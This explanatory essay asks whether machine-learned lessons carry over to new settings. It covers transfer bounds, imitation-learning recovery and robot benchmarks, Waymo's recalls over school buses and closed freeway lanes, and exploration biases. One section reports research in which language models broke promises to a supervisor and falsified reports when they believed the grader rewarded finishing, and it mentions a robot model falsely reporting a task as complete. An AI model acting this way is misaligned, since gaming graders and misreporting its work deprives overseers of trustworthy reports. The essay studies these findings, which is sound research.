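Suppose the robot could have learned only two rules, that pans near the edge are dangerous or that frying fish is dangerous, and that the rule about the edge is always right. In the old kitchen, the robot nearly always put the pan near the edge when it fried fish and further back when it cooked anything else, so the rules disagreed at only 2% of dinners. The new family eats more varied food, and there the rules disagree at 30% of dinners. If the robot learned the rule about fish, its error in the old kitchen was 2%. The distance term is 30% − 2% = 28%, and λ is zero because the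 rule about the edge fits both homes. The bound is therefore

2% + 28% + 0% = 30%,

which is exactly how often the rule about fish is wrong in the new home. A robot that was right 98% of the time in one kitchen can be wrong almost a third of the time in another, although nothing about pans or cats has changed.

The bound is rarely this tight. A large network could have learned so many different rules that some pair of them will usually disagree much more in one setting than in the other, which makes the bound too high to be useful. The theory is more helpful for working out what a robot can check in advance. The robot can estimate the distance term by looking around the new kitchen before it cooks anything, because it doesn't need to know which places are dangerous. It can't estimate λ this way, because λ depends on which places in the new home are dangerous, and the robot would have to learn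 that from a person or an accident. Ben-David and colleagues assume that some rule does well in both settings.

That assumption can fail. Suppose the robot's rules use only the pan's distance from the edge. In one home, the cat jumps up from the floor, so the front of the counter is dangerous. In another, the cat walks along a shelf behind the hob, so the back is dangerous. No rule based on distance alone works in both homes, so λ stays large however long the robot trains. A rule that also used the cat's usual route could work in both.

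A related bound in Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, shows what more practice in the old setting can and can't do. If a learner picks a rule using n examples from the old setting, then with high probability its error in the new one is at most

E* + 2C√(V/n) + 2A + 2D.

Here E* is the error of the best available rule in the new setting, V measures how varied the available rules are, and C is a constant. A is the average difference between the right answers in the two settings, and D is the distance between the situations that occur in them. Four times as many dinners in the old kitchen would halve the term with n but leave the others unchanged. In the toddler's home, D may be large because the robot hasn't dealt with the kettle or the low table before. A may also be large, since a spot that was safe from the cat may be within a child's reach.

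Both bounds give every mistake the same weight, so a robot that needlessly moves ten safe pans scores worse than one that leaves a single pan within the toddler's reach. The bounds apply equally to software that blocks dangerous actions, and such software can miss unfamiliar dangers.

### Small errors that lead to unfamiliar situations

A robot's own errors can put it in unfamiliar situations, even in a familiar place. A policy that imitates people learns from the situations that competent people get into. If the robot's gripper drifts two centimetres to the left, the camera image may look unlike anything in the demonstrations. The next movement is then more likely to be wrong, which takes the robot even further from the situations in the demonstrations.

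Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain how much this can matter. Suppose a task has T steps, each costing between 0 and 1, and the policy departs from the expert's choice with probability ε in the situations that the expert gets into. If errors didn't affect later steps, they would add about Tε to the total cost. But after a mistake at step t, all the remaining T − t steps may go wrong too, so the extra cost can grow with the square of the length of the task, up to a limit of

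T²ε.

With 100 steps and one departure in 10,000, Tε is 0.01 and T²ε is 1.

Their algorithm, DAgger, reduces this problem by collecting corrections in the situations that the learner itself reaches:

1. An expert demonstrates the task, and the software trains a policy to imitate the demonstrations.
2. The policy performs the task, mistakes included, while the software records every situation it gets into. In early rounds, the expert may take over some of the steps.
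3. The expert labels each of these situations with the action they would have taken there.
4. The software adds the new labels to all the earlier data, trains a new policy on everything, and returns to step 2.

A careful cook would never demonstrate what to do with a hot pan that is already hanging over the edge. DAgger would add this situation to the training data as soon as the robot had caused it, with pulling the pan back as the correct action.

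After enough rounds, which grow roughly in proportion to uT, the extra cost of the best policy is at most about

uTε,

where ε is now the error rate in the situations the learner reaches, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the expert can put things right within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. If the expert can't, u may be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than for ordinary imitation. Nobody can put spilled oil back in the pan, however good they are at cooking. DAgger also needs the robot to make its mistakes during training, so a company would have to use a simulator or cold, empty pans.

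Like the guarantee, tests of recovery often cover only situations similar to those in training. *EgoRecovery* (2026) starts its robots from states in which something has gone wrong, such as a table with rubbish still on it after a partial sweep. These states differ from those in training but involve the same types of failure, so the benchmark doesn't test whether learning to finish a sweep helps with an unrelated task.

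### Written lessons in new layouts

LEAF's retries used identical scenes. *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (Yao, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes SimplEvo, which also tests lessons in new scenes. In SimplEvo, GPT-6 Astra directly controls a simulated two-armed robot. After each training episode, the model rewrites a file of lessons about the task, limited to 32 kilobytes. After at most 15 episodes, the file can no longer be changed and the robot moves on to test scenes.

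On EBench, a benchmark with 510 test scenes, the lessons raised the success rate from 46.7% to 81.7%. On the 15 tasks that included both layouts seen in training and new ones, SimplEvo succeeded in 83.1% of the familiar scenes and 87.5% of the new ones. The new layouts don't seem to have been easier, because the same model without the lessons succeeded in only 63.1% of them, compared with 73.8% of the familiar ones. None of the 20 test layouts for loading a dishwasher had appeared in training, and the robot succeeded 17 times with the lessons and once without them.

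Yao and colleagues also ran the robot on a second benchmark, RoboDojo, with and without the lessons, using the same three test layouts for each of 42 tasks. The lessons raised success from 40.8% to 66.1%, averaged over five groups of tasks. Success rose on 20 tasks, stayed the same on 18 and fell on four. On the 12 tasks that tested random changes to the background, lighting, objects and clutter, SimplEvo's success rate stayed at 52% despite the changes, while the two strongest specially trained policies lost 15 and 34 percentage points.

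The robot's movements suggest why the lessons transferred. The file contains both written advice and coordinates from earlier attempts. When a task always used the same layout, about three quarters of the arm's moves in a typical successful episode ended within a centimetre of a stored position. In new layouts, only 11% did, so the robot must have relied mainly on the advice and on what it saw. For example, one lesson is that a single camera view can't confirm that a peg is lined up with a hole, which is true wherever the peg is. The instructions also tell the model to treat its notes as hypotheses and check them against the current images.

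SimplEvo failed in 93 of the 510 test scenes, and in 41 of those failures at least a quarter of the arm's moves ended near stored positions. In one task, the robot had to tighten a nut. Its file held positions from attempts that had worked and attempts that had stalled, and these positions were only a few millimetres apart. In all 20 test episodes of this task, more than half of the moves ended near stored positions, but 14 episodes succeeded and six failed. The stored coordinates didn't capture what made the difference between success and failure.

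Another task, putting pens in a holder, led to something close to a misdirected lesson. In four of seven training successes, the success signal came while the robot was adjusting a pen that already seemed to be in place. The model wrote that this didn't prove the adjustment had mattered, but recommended such adjustments anyway. Although all 20 test layouts had appeared in training, it succeeded in only five tests with the lessons and three without them, so the advice may have been useless rather than harmful. In one failed test, the model reported that all the pens were in the holder, despite a warning in its own file that a pen can appear to be inside when it isn't.

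Lessons from one model can also help others, which matters to a company that wants to copy them across its fleet. With Astra's files, Gemini 3.8 Flash improved from 23.8% to 53.8% on 130 test scenes, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash from 0.8% to 13.1%. DeepSeek gained less partly because it sometimes closed the gripper only to the width of an object, without squeezing it. Astra's files didn't cover this mistake because Astra nearly always closes the gripper fully.

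These results are good evidence that written lessons can carry over to a new layout, at least in simulation. They are weaker evidence that a robot could apply a lesson about a pan and a cat to a kettle and a toddler, because each task had its own file of lessons. Loading a dishwasher in a different kitchen is a smaller change, since the task stays the same.

### New cameras, objects and robot arms

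Recovery from slips seems to transfer fairly widely. In *FailSafe*, Lin, Duan and colleagues (2025) caused slips by shifting, turning or freezing a simulated arm partway through a task, and kept a correction only if replaying the task with it led to success. They trained a vision-language model on 131,000 pairs of slips and corrections, then used it to monitor a vision-language-action model (VLA). Every ten steps, the monitoring model checked for problems and, if it found any, moved the arm itself.

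The model was not trained on images from the camera used in these tests. It still raised the average success rates of three VLAs on three tasks with cubes, from 14.7% to 37.3% for the weakest and from 90.7% to 98.7% for the strongest. On tasks with a ball and a charger, which were also absent from its training data, it raised the strongest VLA's success rate from 53.3% to 70.7%.

Lin and colleagues also tested a different make of robot arm, training the VLA on 1,000 demonstrations per task with the new arm but leaving the watching model unchanged. Success at stacking cubes rose from 56% to 76%, while picking and pushing were already at 100%. Every single-task success rate in the paper is a multiple of 4%, which suggests 25 attempts per task. If so, the gain on the new arm amounts to five more successes.

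This kind of transfer is plausible because a gripper that is too far to the left needs much the same correction whether it is reaching for a cube or a ball. Hidden-cause failures have no such standard correction, so a model trained on displaced grippers would not have detected an error when the robot put the pan near the edge.

### Learning what the grader marks down

A robot can learn the wrong lesson without ordinary training revealing it. Suppose engineers retrain the robot with scores that fall whenever an owner reports an injury. The robot might learn to avoid hurting animals, or to avoid whatever lowers its score. Both rules produce the same behaviour and scores whenever the owner notices the harm, but the robot's behaviour can depend on which rule it learned when the owner is at work or the burn is hidden under fur.

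Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, measured reward-seeking in language models that write code, not in robots. Reward-seeking is how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards, where the grader is the automated process that scores its outputs. They tested intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 from a long run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding high scores. These versions had no safety training.

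The researchers trained two copies of each version on invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, which it needed to finish its task. A version from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. A second test, in which the models could falsify reports, showed a similar pattern.

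Greater sensitivity to instructions in general probably doesn't explain the change. The researchers also invented conflicts over harmless matters of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, leaders or the law, but their choices changed comparatively little when the conflict didn't involve the grader.

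A model that keeps its promises because it expects a grader to check may stop doing so when it doesn't expect a check. Højmark and colleagues add that the usual remedy, training against bad behaviour, may teach such a model only which behaviour is penalised in that setting. The problem is also hard to test for, because models sometimes recognise a test. One wrote that it should follow the users' preference because graders would reward that.

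None of this shows that household robots learn to please a grader. The effect may be weaker in robots that learn mainly by imitation, and the invented documents may have influenced the models in ways that real training would not. But a robot that learns from scores could still be learning to avoid either harm or bad scores, and the company can't tell which by adding more examples of the same kind. It would need cases in which harm and a bad score don't occur together, such as an injury that the usual feedback would miss but a vet finds later.

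### How many clean encounters it takes

Suppose the company updates its robots and wants to show that the lesson has carried over. It records n encounters with the dangerous situation, and nobody gets hurt. If the true rate of harm per encounter is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996.

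| Clean encounters | 95% upper bound on the rate of harm |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

SimplEvo succeeded in all 20 tests on each of four EBench tasks. With only 20 tests per task, the true failure rate on any one of them could still be as high as 14%.

After 300 dinners without a burn, the company can say only that the robot probably burns the cat at fewer than about 1% of dinners. If it used to burn the cat at one dinner in 20, that is at least a fivefold improvement. But if it used to burn the cat at one dinner in 400, a robot that had learned nothing would have a 47% chance of getting through 300 dinners without a burn.

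The bound also applies only to the kinds of encounters in the sample. Three hundred dinners in homes with cats don't show how the robot behaves around toddlers. If the company divides its 300 encounters equally among cats, dogs and toddlers, the bound for each is about 3%. Three hundred dinners in one kitchen with one cautious cat are also weak evidence about other homes, so the company needs to test in many different homes to support a claim about homes in general.

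Unreported injuries weaken the evidence further. If owners report only half of all injuries, the probability of receiving no reports in n encounters is (1 − p/2)ⁿ, and the upper bound on p doubles to about 6/n. The company would then need 600 encounters without a report to show a rate below 1%.

A large fleet can collect encounters quickly. Suppose 1,000 robots each do 40 chores a day, and one chore in 50 brings together something hot, an edge, and a child or an animal. The fleet would have 800 such encounters a day and could pass 300 in less than half a day. But if the lesson hadn't carried over and the rate of harm was still one in 20, about 15 of those 300 encounters would injure someone.

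## A case from the road: driverless cars, school buses and closed lanes

Waymo, owned by Alphabet, already runs a fleet like this. It has about 4,500 driverless cars and carries passengers in 15 US metropolitan areas. In 2025 and 2026, Waymo updated the software its cars share after some drove past stopped school buses, and again after some drove into closed freeway lanes. Both times, some cars later made what looked like the same mistake.

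### The school buses

In the US, drivers usually have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, a folding sign on its side, because children may be crossing the road. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, describes in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) how a Waymo car encountered such a bus in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. The car came out of a side street on the bus's right and stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and away along its left side, passing near students who were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October.

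A video broadcast in September by a local station, WXIA-TV, had prompted the investigation. It showed a Waymo car driving around a school bus (Michigan Public, 2025). NHTSA's file listed only that one incident, but Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, so the regulator thought there had probably been others. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations and Atlanta's public schools six, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

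Waymo gave its explanation in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the regulator, NHTSA. The cars already had a feature for keeping out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that change, when a car was waiting for a school bus, the software sometimes classified the car as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to get out of the way.

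The filing also gives a timetable. Waymo's monitoring picked up the first known event on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then carried on. Engineers looking into a rise in such events found the cause in October. On 30 October, a safety committee decided to release a correction outside the normal schedule, and Waymo installed it in all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The new software puts staying stopped for a school bus ahead of getting out of another vehicle's way. On 10 December, Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles. (A recall is a manufacturer's formal notice of a safety defect. No car had to visit a workshop, since Waymo owned them all and had already updated them.)

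Within eight weeks, the company had noticed the problem, found a specific cause and changed the software in every affected car. But Austin's school district told NHTSA about five more violations in November, after Waymo had said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Some of these cars may not have had the update yet, because the rollout took 12 days. The district asked Waymo to stop operating around schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it could ensure that its cars would obey the law.

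WIRED reported in March 2026 that Waymo had collected data with Austin's school buses at an event in mid-December. Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026) reported that the district had counted 20 incidents by early January. The district then reported two more, on 12 and 14 January. By then the cars' software included the November fix, though it may not yet have used the data from December.

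### One kind of violation, several causes

The violation on 12 January happened for a different reason. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is a preliminary report from the National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates accidents. Shortly before 8 a.m., an empty Waymo car in Austin was driving towards a school bus that was picking up students on the other side of the road. The car was the first vehicle to stop, and it then sent a question to Waymo's remote assistance staff: "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. There was no crash.

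The November fix stopped cars from moving off just to get out of a bus's way. This car stayed where it was until a person gave it a wrong answer. So the fix may have worked as intended and still not have prevented the violation, because asking for help protects people only if the answer is right. The car's question also suggests that its software couldn't tell whether the signals were on. If so, better recognition might also have prevented the violation. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause of this incident or the others in Austin.

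The number of violations is therefore weak evidence of whether a particular fix worked. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 70 of every 100 illegal passes happened because the software classified the car as being in the way, and 30 had other causes. A perfect fix for the 70 would leave the 30, and someone looking only at the total might conclude that it had partly failed. The remaining 30 would still endanger children crossing the road, but they would need different corrections, such as better training for remote assistants.

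Even the original defect came from a combination of the feature for keeping out of the way and the new prediction method. The feature had caused no known trouble with school buses before the new method was introduced. As with the two-handed robot at the door, neither cause alone fully explains what went wrong.

### The regulator's query and Waymo's reply

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query (RQ26006) into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. A recall query examines whether an earlier recall solved the problem, and opening one does not mean NHTSA has found that the recall failed. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post that quotes the filing, says most of the incidents in NHTSA's earlier investigation happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished the update. NHTSA will now assess whether the fix was adequate and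 what caused the later incidents.

That sounds like strong evidence against the fix, but the period after it was much longer than the period before it. Only 8 weeks passed between the first known event and the end of the rollout, while almost 51 weeks passed between the rollout and the query. If the number of encounters with school buses was the same every week, more than half of the incidents would fall in the later period whenever

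weekly rate after ÷ weekly rate before > 8 ÷ 51 ≈ 0.16.

The fix could therefore have prevented more than 80% of violations, and most of those that still occurred would have come after it. But if the regulator's count ended earlier, in mid-March, the later period was only 17 weeks long, and the fix could have cut the weekly rate by at most about half. School holidays also reduce the number of encounters, which would make the fix look more effective than it was.

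Waymo says it has received no citations for passing school buses since March 2026, which may mean later changes worked where the November fix didn't. But a citation requires someone to record the violation and the police or a school district to act on it. The first known event in Waymo's own filing led to no citation. The filing lists 12 citations that the company linked to the defect, all of them between 25 September and 14 November 2025. Schools are also closed for much of the summer, so the cars encounter fewer school buses then.

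Waymo also points to its wider safety record. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, gives the company's figures of 82% fewer injury-causing crashes and 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. If these are right, the cars may prevent many injuries overall, which matters more to public safety than any single habit. They don't show whether the cars learned to stop for school buses, though, because an illegal pass rarely ends in a crash and so hardly affects the figures. None of the violations covered by the December recall led to a collision. (Federal investigators are separately examining a Waymo car that struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, in January 2026.)

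The company said in December 2025 that, with the update, its cars handled school buses better than human drivers do. Human drivers did badly in Austin on 12 January, when five other vehicles passed the same bus. But a fleet can be better than human drivers and still repeat a mistake that its engineers have tried to correct.

### How many repeats happen before a fix

When one car makes a mistake, the rest of the fleet goes on making it until the company installs a correction. The expected number of repeats is

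encounters per day × probability of failure × days of delay.

Suppose that a fleet meets 500 stopped school buses every school day, fails to stay stopped for one in 500, and gets a fix after 40 school days. It will then make

500 × (1/500) × 40 = 40

illegal passes. The number of buses and the failure rate are invented. Forty school days is roughly the time from Waymo's first known event to the end of the rollout.

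Waymo spent most of that time finding the problem and deciding what to do about it. It took 38 days from the first event to decide to release a fix, another 6 to start installing it, and 12 more to finish. Updating thousands of machines is quick compared with working out what to change. A human driver who is fined may change the same day, but other drivers don't learn from that fine.

A company with a larger fleet notices problems sooner, because they come up more often, but its cars also repeat them more often before they are fixed. Suppose the company in the example starts work after the fifth violation and then needs 35 school days to install a fix. At one violation a day, there are 5 violations before the work starts and 35 during it, or 40 in total. If the fleet is five times as large, the fifth violation comes on the first day, but another 175 follow before the fix is complete. To keep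 the total at 40, the company would need to install the fix within 7 school days of the fifth violation. This may soon matter in practice, as Claims Journal pointed to reports that Waymo plans to expand its fleet fivefold, to 20,000 cars.

The formula also assumes that the fix works completely. If the fix removes only half of the failures, the fleet keeps committing one violation every two school days until someone corrects the rest.

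Shared software can also spread a mistake. According to Waymo's filing, the defect appeared with one software release and affected all 3,067 cars. One person's bad driving habit usually doesn't spread to 3,000 other drivers within a few weeks. Many cars can even fail on the same day, as Waymo found on freeways.

### Closed freeway lanes

On 11 April 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into freeway roadworks. Five cars did the same on 19 April. Another Waymo filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), says the company restricted freeway driving until it had made changes, including improvements to how its cars recognised and responded to closures. Then on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes where construction was under way.

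According to the filing, the software in the May incidents may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. These faults need different corrections, because better recognition would not help a car that already detects the cones but drives between them. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day and decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 vehicles. Its new software was better at recognising construction zones, gave them more weight against other hazards, and slowed the car when it might be in one. The company also made its remote assistants better able to help a car that had entered a zone. Freeway driving resumed from 25 June.

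The incidents started again in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that Waymo's cars were involved in eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November, Waymo updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the recall notice quoted by Wilkins (2026) in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*. Rivers reports three more incidents on 9 November.

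The order of events matters here, and the reports disagree about it. Potter says three cars entered a closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame on 5 November, which would put the incident before the update. Rivers and Wilkins, who both draw on the recall documents, say the cars entered after it. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, published on 17 November, says the Burlingame incident happened "last week", which also fits 9 November, so the later date is probably right. It is less clear whether those three cars had already received the update.

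California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November, calling its driverless freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety". It noted that the new incidents happened after the 18 May incidents had already led to restrictions and corrections. It also cited a car that had tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic on another freeway. Waymo then suspended freeway rides everywhere, and on 19 November it filed recall 26E086, which covers 4,488 vehicles. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the company was still working on a remedy and that the closed-lane incidents had caused no collisions or injuries.

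Waymo's fixes seem to have been too narrow. After its cars missed signs in Phoenix, Waymo improved how they handled closures, but a month later cars drove between cones in California. It then improved how the cars recognised construction zones and weighed them against other hazards, but they still entered closed lanes in the autumn.

The 13 entries in the earlier recall, however, happened on only three dates, 12 of them on just two. Cars with the same software that reach the same closure are likely to make the same choice, so seven entries in one day may be one failure repeated seven times. If the cars that entered closures on 9 November had the update, those three entries show that it didn't prevent every entry, but not whether it made entries rarer. The later recall also includes Waymo's sixth-generation system, while the earlier one covered only the fifth. Engineers may need to adapt a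 lesson for one generation and test it again for the next.

Waymo has described the episodes as "largely isolated incidents", and they were rare compared with the number of miles its cars drive. But the regulator was worried because they kept happening after corrections, and a low overall rate doesn't show that the corrections worked.

### Keeping cars away from the danger

A car that stays off freeways can't enter a closed freeway lane. Keeping cars off freeways is the only correction in the series that doesn't depend on the software recognising a new arrangement of signs, cones and workers. The software only has to identify which roads are freeways, which it can do from a map, so the correction works as well at a new closure as at the one in Burlingame.

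Withdrawal is also fast. In May, Waymo restricted freeway driving the day after seven cars entered the construction zone, while the new software began reaching the fleet only four weeks later. In the formula for repeats, withdrawal cuts the number of encounters to zero while engineers work on the cause.

The company has used the same approach for flooded roads. According to an NHTSA letter about that recall, Waymo's interim remedy was to tighten limits on driving in bad weather and update its maps while it developed a permanent one. All the affected cars had the interim update by 20 April 2026. Weather forecasts are less exact than road maps, so keeping cars away from floods depends more on predicting accurately where and when the danger will arise.

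Some dangers aren't confined to an area that cars can avoid. A school bus, for example, may stop on almost any street. The Austin district's request would have kept Waymo's cars away from schools at certain times, but buses also pick up children along their routes, as on 12 January. To be sure of avoiding them, Waymo would have had to stop its cars across the city during those hours. Police officers directing traffic may also appear at any junction. Waymo's other recall of 19 November followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily hid the officer from view. The company responded by changing the software and finished the update on 6 November.

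Withdrawing from freeways also has drawbacks. Passengers lose the freeway service, and longer trips on ordinary streets may bring their own risks. The household robot would be doing the same thing if it never fried anything while the cat was at home.

After withdrawing from freeways, Waymo returned in June with software that turned out to be inadequate. It is now testing there with trained specialists behind the wheel, who can step in when a car makes a mistake. The California regulator wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before it lifts the restriction.

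### What a firm verdict would need

The most important missing figure is how often Waymo's cars met a stopped school bus, before the fix and after it. Neither the regulator nor the company has published the real figures, and Bot Mutiny notes that even the total number of incidents is hidden, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that the cars illegally passed 40 buses in 20,000 encounters before the fix, a rate of 0.2%, and another 60 buses afterwards. If those 60 came from 120,000 encounters, the rate fell by three quarters, to 0.05%. If they came from 30,000 encounters, the rate was still 0.2% and the fix achieved nothing. Most of the violations came after the fix in both cases, so the number of violations alone can't show whether it worked.

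The same gap affects Waymo's claim about citations. By the 3/n bound, a clean record since March would be strong evidence after 30,000 encounters but weak evidence after 300. For freeways, the equivalent figure is the number of closed lanes the cars came to, including those they avoided.

Investigators also need the date, software version and cause of each incident. Without these, they can't tell whether a car still had the old software, had the fix but failed anyway, or followed a wrong answer from a remote assistant. They must also know how closely people were watching for violations. The bus in the January incident had cameras that record vehicles passing its stop arms, and a district with such cameras will find violations that a district without them misses. Schools may have watched Waymo's cars more closely once the problem became news, which would raise the count after the fix even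 if the cars behaved no worse.

Waymo probably has much of this information. According to its December filing, engineers found the defect while analysing "increased rates of events" in which cars passed school buses, and calculating a rate requires a measure of how much the cars had driven or how many buses they had met.

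## Too little exploration to discover a mistake

Waymo could tell that its fixes were incomplete because its cars kept meeting school buses and closed lanes. A robot gets no such evidence about actions it never takes. If it always leaves the pan near the edge of the counter, it can learn how often that goes wrong, but not whether the back of the counter would work better.

An agent has to balance exploration, which means trying something new, against exploitation, which means using what it already knows. Exploration may waste time or do damage, but an agent that never explores can't discover that it has been wrong. Researchers study this trade-off with bandit problems, named after slot machines, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among several options and sees only the payoff of the one it chose. A greedy agent always picks the option with the best average payoff so far.

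### One failure that ends the search

Suppose a robot opens jars with a grip that it knows, from thousands of jars, works half the time. A new grip would work 70% of the time, but there is a 30% chance that it slips the first time the robot tries it. If it does, the new grip's average is 0%, and a greedy robot never uses it again. The old grip keeps working half the time, so the robot never discovers its mistake.

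A robot that estimates more carefully can make the same mistake. If it began by treating every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, one failure would lower its estimate for the new grip to a third, which is still below a half. It can also give up on the new grip after a first success. If it abandons the grip as soon as failures outnumber successes, it has a 0.3 / 0.7 ≈ 43% chance of doing so at some point. After that, it has about 200 avoidable failures per thousand jars. The gap between what an agent obtained and what the best policy would have obtained is called regret, and here it grows for as long as the robot opens jars.

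*Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) shows that a greedy agent can get stuck like this when its assumptions allow a "decoy", a false account of the payoffs that is right about the option the agent is using but makes that option the best. In the jar example, one decoy is a world where the old grip works 50% of the time and the new one 30%. Using the old grip can never rule that out. If a decoy exists, a greedy agent that starts with one trial of each option has some chance of staying with the wrong one forever, though the chance may be tiny. If none exists, the agent learns to choose well. For example, a robot that knew the two success rates added up to 120% could work out the new grip's rate from the old grip's. In some problems where payoffs depend on the situation in a simple way, a greedy agent also succeeds if the situations are diverse enough, so a robot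 that works in many kitchens may do some of its exploring without deliberately experimenting.

The usual remedy is to give neglected options a bonus. One method, the upper confidence bound, scores each option as

average so far + √(2 ln t / n),

where t is the number of choices so far and n is how often the agent has tried that option. After 10,000 jars, of which only one was opened with the new grip, the new grip scores about 4.3 and the old one about 0.54, so the robot tries the new one again. But this method keeps returning to every option, though more and more rarely, including those that turned out badly. With jars that costs very little. In the cat's kitchen, it would mean leaving hot oil near the edge again from time to time.

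### A harmful habit with a clean record

An agent can also fail to discover a mistake that it makes every day. Suppose a habit injures someone once in 100 uses. The chance of no injury in 50 uses is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61.

About 60% of robots with this habit would therefore have had no accident after 50 uses, so they would have no mistake to learn from. Trying a safer alternative 50 times wouldn't reveal the danger, because those uses would also pass without an injury. The robots would discover the danger only by repeating the harmful habit until it injured someone.

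The two problems can reinforce each other. Suppose the robot once put the pan at the back of the counter and knocked over a bottle. It has used the edge for the 50 dinners since, and nobody has been hurt. It has now recorded one failure in one attempt for the safe place and none in 50 for the dangerous one.

Pooling records across a fleet helps with both. If 1,000 robots each tried the new grip once, the company would see about 700 successes. It would also have a 95% chance of seeing an injury the first 300 times the fleet used the harmful habit. A single robot can detect the danger sooner if it counts near misses. If the pan slides or wobbles one time in ten, the chance of seeing no warning in 50 uses is about 0.5%.

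### The hot stove effect

People and organisations repeat what has worked and drop what hasn't. If they overestimate an option, they keep using it and find out, but if they underestimate it, they stop using it and the error remains. This biases them against risky and unfamiliar options, even if they don't dislike risk. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat that sits on a hot stove lid and afterwards won't sit on a cold one either.

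*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) shows that the bias remains even when a bad experience only makes the learner try something less often. In one example, an option's payoffs average zero, with a standard deviation of 1. A learner tries it twice, then ten more times if the average was positive but only once more if it was negative. After a first average of +1, the ten extra results pull the expected final average down to about 0.17. After a first average of −1, the one extra result brings it up only to about −0.67. Across all learners, the mean final average is −0.14 instead of zero, and about 59% of them underestimate the option. Bayes' rule removes the bias on average, but in the standard case with bell-shaped distributions, most learners still end up too pessimistic.

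This partly supports the hopeful view, since a robot that overreacts to a burn is unlikely to cause the same burn again. But avoidance also removes the evidence that would correct a wrong diagnosis. A robot that attributes the burn to the fish stops frying fish, so it never observes that fish can be fried safely with the pan further back. *The Irrational Machine* (2025) describes a simple version of this over-caution, in which a simulated agent that remembers a bad outcome in a short corridor keeps taking a longer detour. The paper suggests treating this by making the agent test the avoided route again.

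People often get that test from others. *Hot Stove Effect*, a summary of this research, points out that friends and bosses expose us to things we would otherwise avoid. Similarly, a household robot's owner can tell it to fry the fish anyway. Waymo's supervised freeway tests serve a similar purpose, because the company couldn't tell whether its cars had improved if they stayed off freeways altogether.

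Denrell and March also found that slower or less reliable learning weakens the bias, because the learner gives up less quickly. They add that such a learner also persists longer with options that really are bad. A robot that learned this way could burn a second cat.

### How well current models explore

Language models often behave as if they followed a greedy rule. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) had models pass arithmetic questions to one of two helpers, one of which answered correctly 60% of the time and the other 50%. Each run lasted 50 rounds. All three models, including GPT-5, tended to settle on one helper within a few rounds and stay with it, and in many runs they chose the worse one. In their larger experiments, asking the models to balance exploration and exploitation often worked less well than choosing helpers at random.

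*Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tested models on searching a tree of hidden rewards in which some branches start well and then stall. With 60 queries, GPT-5 reached 77% of the best possible reward, compared with 97% for a program a few lines long. Models did better when the researchers split the same number of queries among several independent attempts, although this can't help an ideal explorer. Each new attempt probably gave the model another chance to avoid committing to the wrong branch. *OdysseyArena* (2026) found a similar weakness in Gemini 3 Pro, which explored too little in 38 of 47 failed runs the researchers examined.

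Those models are older than the best ones of late 2026, and newer ones may explore better. But on some tasks in the LEAF experiments of Xie and colleagues, both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 nearly always repeated the choice that had just failed.

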